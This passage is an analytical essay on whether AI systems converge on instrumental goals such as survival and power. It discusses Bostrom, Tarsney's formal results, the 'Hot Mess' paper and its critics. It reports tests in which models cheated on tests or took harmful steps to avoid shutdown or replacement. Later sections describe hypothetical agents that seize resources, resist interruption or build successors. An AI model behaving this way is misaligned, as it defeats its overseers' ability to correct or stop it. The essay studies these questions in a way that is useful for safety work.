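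We could try to tell these explanations apart by changing the situation. If the model has only learned a trick, it should use the trick mainly on tasks that resemble its training. If it wants to pass tests, it should look for new ways to pass unfamiliar ones and stop cheating when there are no tests. The reports that Yudkowsky and Soares cite do not show which explanation is true.

Carlsmith, writing soon after their book came out in 2025, found that most misbehaviour in AI systems served aims that people could recognise. The systems were trying to be helpful, to avoid harm or to finish a task, or had switched to playing a different character. Some may also have come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not yet seen an especially worrying case of a system pursuing a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation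 for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also calls it unproven that models can develop stable objectives that would give them a lasting reason to undermine human control.

Some of the odder examples concern tastes and ways of thinking. According to research by Christoph Heilig that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, GPT-5 wrote prose full of tortured metaphors that other models rated highly and human readers found dreadful. Carlsmith had the impression of a "strange, alien mind" when he read some models' written reasoning. But a system can think in an alien way about a familiar goal. A chess program does not think like a human player, but we still know it is trying to win.

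### Do a model's preferences fit together?

Bostrom's argument depends on machines pursuing their goals consistently enough for us to predict what they will do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) examined the preferences that language models express when they compare possible states of the world. Larger models' preferences changed less when the same comparison appeared in a different form. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller.

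Three options make three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choices, and two of these are circular. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would therefore make circular choices 25% of the time. A model whose choices are circular much less often than this is not just answering at random.

The study then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains that the study used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as slightly uncertain, so the chooser can waver between options with similar utilities. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and each utility varies around its average in a bell curve with a variance of 0.5. The difference between any two then has a variance of 1, so the chooser will prefer A to B about 84% of the time and A to C about 98%. These functions described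 the choices of larger language models more accurately.

These results count against the view that a model's answers are a jumble of biases from its training data, but they don't show that its values are alien. If a model ranked outcomes exactly as a thoughtful human author would, its preferences could be both consistent and familiar. *Utility Engineering* also describes the utilities as a value system that guides the models' actions, but comparing outcomes is different from acting to bring them about. For example, someone may always say she would rather be fit than unfit and still never exercise.

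The results also do not contradict Heylighen's point that a model's values seem to vary with the request. A person might give the same answers to a questionnaire every week and still behave differently at work and at a football match. To predict what an AI agent will do over a month of work, we would need to know whether its preferences stay the same when its instructions, companions and circumstances change.

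### Consistent mistakes and scattered ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at behaviour in a different way. If a capable machine is pursuing the wrong goal, they reasoned, it should go wrong in the same way each time. If it is just a mess, its mistakes should vary. They gave models each task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

ERROR = BIAS² + VARIANCE

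Bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Suppose two agents must each order 100 boxes of paper. The first always orders 103. Its bias is 3 and its variance is 0, so its error, which is the bias squared plus the variance, is 9. The second is equally likely to order 97 or 103. Its average is right, so its bias is 0, but its variance is 9 and its error is the same. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0% for the first agent and 100% for the second.

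Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones had much more scattered errors than the shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response nearly every time, which we would not expect from a system with a settled attitude to its own survival.

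The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over many steps.

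Averaging several answers reduces the variance. With o4-mini, the variance fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging 32 answers would cut it to about 1/32. This works for exam questions, but not for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending an email. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may often look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

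Critics think this goes well beyond the evidence. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is only the proportion of error that comes from variance. Suppose an agent's squared bias falls from 9 to 0.01 and its variance falls from 1 to 0.09. Its total error drops from 10 to 0.1 and it is more consistent than before, but its error-incoherence rises from 10% to 90%. A rock, the post adds, is extremely coherent by the same measure. The post also argues that the experiments show larger models were mostly as consistent as smaller ones or more so. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had confused readers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for AI safety, especially regarding superintelligence.

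*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* sets aside the dispute about definitions and argues that the experiments would not establish the conclusion. One reason for doubt is that Hägele and colleagues did not think the training rewards for the tasks they studied differed much from what people wanted. Where rewards do differ from what people want, as with code that only has to pass a few tests, they worry that the resulting bias would dominate the errors of more capable models. The study therefore provides little evidence about the cases that concern Yudkowsky and Soares most.

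Varied behaviour can also come from a constant goal. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a clever opponent is to choose at random, so a player who cares only about winning will vary their moves. A machine with a wrong goal might likewise try different harmful plans at different times. Bostrom never claimed that we could predict exactly what a machine will do, so scattered results count against his view only if they show that the machine is bad at reaching its goals.

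The experiments by Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models they tested have trouble pursuing a goal consistently over long tasks. A model that loses track of its goal after an hour is unlikely to carry out a plan to acquire resources over several years. This may change, because AI companies are working hard to build systems that can stick to difficult tasks for longer.

### Instinct, imitation or reasoning?

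Beavers plug holes in their dams, which keeps their ponds full. But according to studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention, beavers react to the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that have been silenced. An animal that wanted a full pond and reasoned about how to get one would plug the silent leaks too. The beaver plugs leaks without reasoning about why this is useful, so the behaviour fails when the sound is missing.

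A machine could acquire a useful habit in the same way. Reinforcement learning rewards success, and persistence helps a model succeed at many different tasks. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a model that behaved with striking determination in a computer security exercise, although its developers had trained it to solve general puzzles, not to hack. They conclude that such drive comes automatically with training. The model's drive might be real skill at finding means, which it could use for any goal, or it might be closer to the beaver's instinct. One success in an unfamiliar setting slightly favours the first explanation.

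Fourie uses Aristotle to distinguish two ways a machine might come to behave as if it had an instrumental goal. Sometimes the behaviour follows from the purpose people have given the machine, just as a saw, in Aristotle's example, has to be made of iron if it is to cut. At other times, the machine's training, its users' requests and its surroundings may happen to combine to produce behaviour that looks purposeful but does not follow from the machine's purpose. Fourie describes the empirical evidence on instrumental goals as limited, so it is often hard to know which has happened.

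In tests that Yudkowsky and Soares cite, some models took harmful steps to avoid being shut down or replaced. The convergence thesis predicts this behaviour, but a good imitator of human writing might also produce it. Stories are full of characters who fight for their lives, including computers like HAL, and the writings of people who worry about AI contain many more examples. Heylighen remarks that if anything in a model's training pointed towards turning people into paperclips, it would be the commentaries on Bostrom's thought experiment. If a model acts out a prediction from its training data, its behaviour does not independently confirm the prediction.

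A model may also be playing a part that its instructions suggest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes took extreme actions when the instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences "for its goals" and left it no ethical way to protect itself. A model could reasonably read this as a cue to play a ruthless character. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a model that plays a grizzled sea captain does not become one, and they infer that a model that acts friendly may not be friendly. But if role-play makes friendly behavior poor evidence about a model's goals, the same is true of hostile behavior.

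One way to recognise an instrumental goal is to see whether the agent drops it once it is no longer useful. Suppose an AI agent runs an online shop and is building up a large cash reserve. The owner then guarantees to pay all the shop's bills. If the agent was saving only to keep the shop open, it should stop. If it carries on, it may have come to value money for its own sake, or it may just have a habit of saving.

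Even this test may not distinguish reasoning from imitation, because a sensible human shopkeeper would also stop saving. People have written down their means-end reasoning for thousands of years, and a model that imitates it well will choose sensible means in any situation people have written about. In one sense, this would support the claim that humans and machines share a process, since the machine would have learned its way of reasoning from us. But it would not show that a truly alien machine, one with no human teachers, would reason the same way.

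The two explanations predict different behavior where good means for software differ from good means for a person. Suppose an agent knows that an exact copy of itself, with the same goal and memories, is about to take over its work. If the agent pleads for its life, it is probably imitating people, since its goal gives it little reason to care about being stopped. If it accepts being stopped but objects strongly to a proposal to change the copy's goal, that would be better evidence that it is reasoning from the goal. Few people in books behave like that, but Bostrom's essay describes agents that do, so a careful experimenter would also have to rule out that the model had learned the behavior from the essay.

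Imitation would not make a dangerous machine safe. If a model empties a bank account because it is acting like an embezzler in a novel, the owner still loses the money. But we would have to predict its behaviour differently. Unlike an agent that reasons only from its goal, an agent that imitates people might take revenge when it gains nothing by it, or show mercy when mercy prevents it from reaching its goal.

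## Which questions about an agent still depend on knowing its goals?

Suppose a machine does reason from its goal, as Bostrom's machines do, but we don't know the goal. Bostrom expects it to pursue things like resources and better technology, but he doesn't claim to know how. He warns that its behaviour may be hard to predict even if it has convergent instrumental reasons and recognises them, because a superintelligent machine could think of plans that would never occur to us, perhaps using undiscovered physical effects.

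We may not even know which technologies a machine would want. Bostrom lists several reasons why a machine without rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. The machine might have no use for the technology, or have a final goal that forbids it. If it feared that it would one day split into factions, it might avoid inventing weapons they could use on each other. To tell whether any of these reasons applies, we would need to know something about what the machine wants. Gallow proves more generally that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So if we assume only that a machine is rational, we can never be certain which of two such acts it will prefer, and can at best conclude that one is more likely.

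### Power without a known purpose

Tarsney asks how much we can predict about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. He represents its situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy the agent could follow gives every outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls the resulting set of probabilities a lottery. At each position in the tree, the agent has a range of lotteries to choose from, and it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

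To model our ignorance, Tarsney draws the agent's utility function at random, subject to three conditions:

- **Symmetry.** If we swap the utilities of any outcomes, the result is as likely as the original, so no outcome starts out as the favourite.
- **Regularity.** We cannot rule out any region of possible utility functions in advance, however small.
- **Non-uniformity.** There is zero probability that the agent values every outcome equally, because such an agent would have no goals.

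Unlike Gallow, Tarsney does not assume that the values of outcomes are independent, but under symmetry he still cannot assume that an agent will value similar outcomes alike.

Tarsney then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one ranked as more powerful. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing utilities that meets the three conditions. Because these definitions concern what agents choose, they partly answer Thorstad's objection that something can be useful without anyone pursuing it.

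Whether power is convergent depends on how we define it. Tarsney considers four ways one position can be more powerful than another.

| Sense of power | What the more powerful position offers | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and at least one more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to shift the probabilities a little in any direction | With probability 1 |
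| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, once we relabel the outcomes | At least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, once we relabel the outcomes | More than half the time |

As an example of inclusion, suppose one position lets the agent secure A or B, and another lets it secure A, B or C. If the agent values no two outcomes equally, there is a 1/3 chance that it likes C best, in which case it chooses the second position. Otherwise both positions are equally good and it picks one at random. It therefore chooses the second position with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

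Interiority gives a firmer prediction. Suppose that in one position, each of three outcomes has a probability of 1/3 whatever the agent does. In another, the agent can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. Any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes will prefer the second position and run some risk to reach it. If failure means the worst outcome, an agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 would accept a risk of up to 1/3. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 would accept only up to 1/9, because the extra power raises its expected utility from 2/3 to 3/4. So without knowing an agent's goals, we can predict that it would take some risk for this kind of power, but not how much.

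The predictions get weaker when we have to relabel the outcomes. In one of Tarsney's examples, the first option gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The second lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If we swap A and B in the first option, it matches one of the two choices in the second. But an agent that prefers A to B will take the first option and an agent that prefers B to A will take the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

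Tarsney thinks these results partly vindicate Bostrom's list. A dead agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery over outcomes. If a living agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, then by surviving it keeps that option and usually has others. Similarly, free information never narrows an agent's choices, because the agent can always act as if it had not learned it. The case for resources is weaker, since few resources help with every possible goal.

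The argument about survival assumes that being dead and being alive but idle lead to the same outcomes, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation. An agent might care about the difference, and people might treat an idle machine differently from a dismantled one. More generally, he accepts that real choices will rarely if ever fit the first two senses of power, because nearly everything an agent does closes off some possibilities.

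### Two kinds of power that we cannot rank

When every option closes off something, an agent may have to give up one kind of power to get another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would be even weakly convergent. His proof uses a choice between being able to exclude an outcome and being able to promote one. With three outcomes, excluding one leaves a probability of 1/2 for each of the other two, while promoting one raises its probability to 3/5 and leaves 1/5 for each of the other two.

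| Agent | Utilities of the three outcomes | Expected utility of excluding one | Expected utility of promoting one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1, 1, 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please finds most outcomes good and wants protection from the few bad ones, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few outcomes it likes. Under Tarsney's three conditions, nearly all random agents could be easy to please, or nearly all could be hard to please, so we can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

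We could get an answer by assuming more about the agent. Suppose its best outcome is worth 1, its worst 0 and its middle one x. Excluding the worst outcome gives an expected value of (1 + x)/2, and promoting the best gives 3/5 + x/5, so exclusion is better when x is greater than 1/3. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent has a two-thirds chance of preferring exclusion. But we have no reason to think that alien goals are distributed this way.

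A more sophisticated measure of power doesn't help. Tarsney considers averaging, across all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give each set. In this example, exclusion scores about 0.69 and promotion 0.65, so exclusion gives the agent more power by this measure. Yet if most agents are hard to please, most will choose promotion.

### Absolute power

The difficulty disappears if the agent can get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes every other kind, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any other position, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In the example, the hard-to-please agent would give up its power to promote an outcome for a 65% chance of absolute power, even if failure meant the worst outcome, because its expected utility would rise from 0.6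 to 0.65. The easy-to-please agent already has an expected utility of 1 from excluding its worst outcome, so it would not take any risk to get absolute power.

Tarsney concludes that convergence is more informative about machines that have a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may reveal little about machines in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for that much and where seeking power often means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Unfortunately, this means we can best predict the behaviour of the machines we would be least able to stop. The most useful calculation, which Tarsney leaves open, would be how likely a random agent is to seek power when it will probably fail and would lose a lot by failing.

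Even if we knew that a machine would seek power, we would not know whether it wanted to take ours. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested something else, the others would go along. So each of them has absolute power over the toppings. People compete for power when they want different things and will not defer to each other.

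Gallow observes that if power means the ability to serve one's own ends, we don't know what power would look like for an agent whose ends we don't know. We also have no reason to think that such an agent could gain power only at our expense. Tarsney avoids the first problem by defining power without reference to the agent's goals, but his pizza example shows that he still faces the second. The example is only mildly reassuring, because a machine with absolute power could override everyone else whenever it liked. People would keep their power only as long as the machine let them.

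An agent might also dislike seeking power for its own sake. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about its goals, we should think it just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so the two possibilities may roughly cancel out. They would not cancel out if engineers had successfully trained a machine to refuse power, but then we would know something about its goals.

### Most goals and most plans

Some people try to avoid the question of what a machine wants by arguing that the danger lies in the task. According to Rob Bensinger, if we picked a plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as emulating a human brain on a computer, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. Alex Turner replies to this kind of argument in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (2026). He is a research scientist at Google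 DeepMind, writing here in a personal capacity, and was the first author of the theorem about rearranged rewards.

Turner points out that Bensinger's claim is about most plans for achieving one difficult goal, whereas the convergence thesis is about most goals. Either could be true without the other. Suppose only one of 1,000 ways to raise £10,000 is robbing a bank. Robbery might still be the best plan for every goal that needs the money by tonight. Conversely, even if 990 of 1,000 plans for building a new kind of reactor were deadly, the best plan for each person who wants one might be among the other ten.

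Both claims also depend on what Turner calls "AI psychology", meaning anything that affects how a machine works out what to do next. He imagines standing in a corridor with bananas behind a one-way door at one end and apples behind a one-way door at the other. He has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both, whatever his psychology. But the layout does not determine which fruit he will choose.

Facts about the world determine which plans would work, but not which one a machine will pick. Suppose the best harmful plan has an 85% chance of success and the best harmless one has an 80% chance. A machine that cares only about success will choose the harmful plan. A machine that rejects harmful plans will choose the other and accept a chance of success five percentage points lower. Researchers call this sacrifice the "alignment tax". We can work out its size from facts about the world, but we need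 to know the machine's psychology to predict whether it will accept the sacrifice. Turner accepts that for a few tasks, such as torturing everyone forever, the danger does come from the task itself, because there is no harmless way to do it.

One commenter on Turner's post thinks this misses the force of Bensinger's argument. If someone closes a sliding door between two connected containers of gas, neither container will end up with more than 55% of the gas, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that uneven. A device that tracked every particle and moved the door at the right moments could produce a more uneven split, but the rarity of such arrangements is still a good first explanation of why an ordinary person won't. Similarly, if nearly every computer program that would produce a device for uploading minds would also kill humanity, that might explain why a real attempt would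 go badly, even if some AI system could in principle be an exception. The commenter doesn't claim that AI is actually like the gas.

Turner answers that the problem would still come from how we generate programs, and that how much psychology matters depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter agrees with the first point but thinks it can still be fair to blame the space of programs.

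The comparison with gas seems right for a machine that ignores harm when choosing a plan. For other machines, surgery is a better comparison. Nearly every way of cutting into someone to remove her appendix would kill her, but surgeons rarely kill their patients, because they choose their cuts with the patient's survival in mind. We can learn how much care a task requires by counting plans, but not whether the machine will take that care.

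Other commenters questioned the word "psychology". One thought it invited anthropomorphism, though he agreed that what goes on inside a machine matters. Another said that Turner's definition concerns how likely a machine is to adopt each possible policy, from which we may learn nothing about its inner workings. If so, we could sometimes predict what a machine will do without understanding how it thinks, provided we had another way of knowing which policies were likely.

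### Pi, an island and a deadline

We may not need to know an agent's whole goal to answer the questions we care about. In Tarsney's example, we only needed to know whether the agent was easy to please, not which outcomes it liked.

Three hypothetical agents are good at finding ways to achieve their goals. The first wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, forever. The second cares only about what happens on a single island, but we don't know what it wants to happen there. The third has an unknown goal that expires at midnight, three hours from now, so nothing after that matters to it.

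The pi machine has a reason to gather resources without limit, since more computers and energy mean more digits. Impatience might not stop it. Suppose launching a space probe uses 1 unit of resources and the probe brings back 3 a year later, and the machine values resources 5% less for each year it has to wait. A launch today returns the equivalent of 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 units. The machine currently places much less value on both the resources used and the resources returned by a launch in 100 years, but the return is still worth 2.85 times what the launch uses. Bostrom uses this kind of reasoning to argue that such a machine would keep expanding until the remaining matter in the universe was out of reach.

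Bostrom argues that an agent like the island one could use resources from far away to defend its territory and to work out how best to use it. Like the agent that Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled, it would be willing to strip a region it didn't care about. It would stop when the next improvement would do the island more harm than good.

The third agent has no use for a power station that will take a year to build. It might still want to steal electricity for the next three hours, or empty a bank account if it could spend the money before midnight. After midnight it would have no reason to hold on to anything. This depends on its goal being about tonight. If a machine's present goal concerned the next century, and it expected engineers to delete that goal at midnight, it might spend the evening building a successor.

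The bargains each agent would accept depend partly on how long its goal lasts. Thompson (2025) uses an economic model to argue that a superintelligent machine with no rivals would have reason not to take everything people have if it had a lasting stake in what they produce. Suppose the pi machine could seize 100 units of computing equipment now, which would end human production, or take 10 units a year indefinitely. If it is patient enough, it will leave people to work. But if it could replace them with automated factories that gave it 15 units a year, it would have no reason to keep them. So people could rely on the machine as a trading partner only while they produced more for it than any replacement would.

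The island agent might be easier to satisfy. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) suggests reducing the danger by building systems whose demand for resources we could satisfy by giving up little. Suppose a treaty gave the agent 99% of what it could ever achieve for the island. Even if winning a war would give it the remaining 1%, a 2% chance of losing everything would make war a bad choice. But this works only if the agent trusts people to keep the treaty.

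The third agent would not accept half the world's wealth if it had to wait until tomorrow. Thompson argues that people could still persuade a machine with no long-term stake to trade instead of stealing, by threatening to withhold what they would produce later. This agent would respond to that threat only if it expected to receive those goods before midnight. People could supply its electricity an hour at a time, so that if it stole anything at nine, it would lose the supplies due at ten and eleven. Once it had received the last hour's supply, they would have nothing left to withhold.

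The agents would also respond differently to interruptions and threats. A three-hour pause would barely affect the pi machine, because it has forever to make up the time. The same pause would ruin the third agent's chances, so it might resist strongly at nine o'clock but not at all at one minute past midnight. A threat of prison next week would not deter it. The island agent has a single target that people could threaten and that it can't move. This might make it cautious, but would also give it a strong reason to disarm anyone who could attack the island.

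It is much harder to say whether their success would be bad for people. The pi machine would eventually want the matter and energy that people need, because no number of digits would be enough. We know that the island agent's goal does not concern people elsewhere, though its methods could harm them. The islanders might flourish if it wanted them to, or all die if it wanted the island empty. The third agent might want to win a game of chess before midnight, or to release a deadly virus. Its deadline limits how much power it can use, but the harm it does could last long after the deadline.

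### Knowing the form of a goal but not its content

Most of these answers depend on formal features of the goals, most importantly how long the goal lasts, how much of the world it covers and whether the agent can ever fully satisfy it. It also matters whether the agent counts harm to others as a loss. This feature is less purely formal, because if we know that an agent cares about people, we know part of what it wants. But we could know that and still have no idea what else it wanted. If the island agent cared enough about not harming people anywhere, it would leave the rest of us alone whatever its plans for the island.

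No single feature is enough to make an agent safe. The island agent's small territory does not limit how many resources it wants, though it might accept a treaty if its goal could be fully satisfied. The third agent's deadline rules out long projects but makes it careless about what happens afterward. To predict what an agent will do, we need to know how these features combine and what the agent is able to do.

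We could sometimes learn some features of an agent's goal without learning the rest. Engineers might design a machine to care only about finishing one task by a certain date, and let its users choose the task. The engineers would then know the deadline before anyone had chosen the task. But they would have to make sure that the machine's actual goal included the deadline, and good behaviour on short training tasks would not be enough to show this.

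Behaviour can also provide evidence of an agent's goals. If Arbital's travellers, who found the superconducting cable, had also found foundations that took 50 years to lay and would last for another thousand, they could have inferred that the builders, or whoever directed them, probably cared about the distant future. They could have inferred much less from finding only a tent, because builders with long-term goals might have only just arrived, or might not want visitors to know how long they planned to stay.
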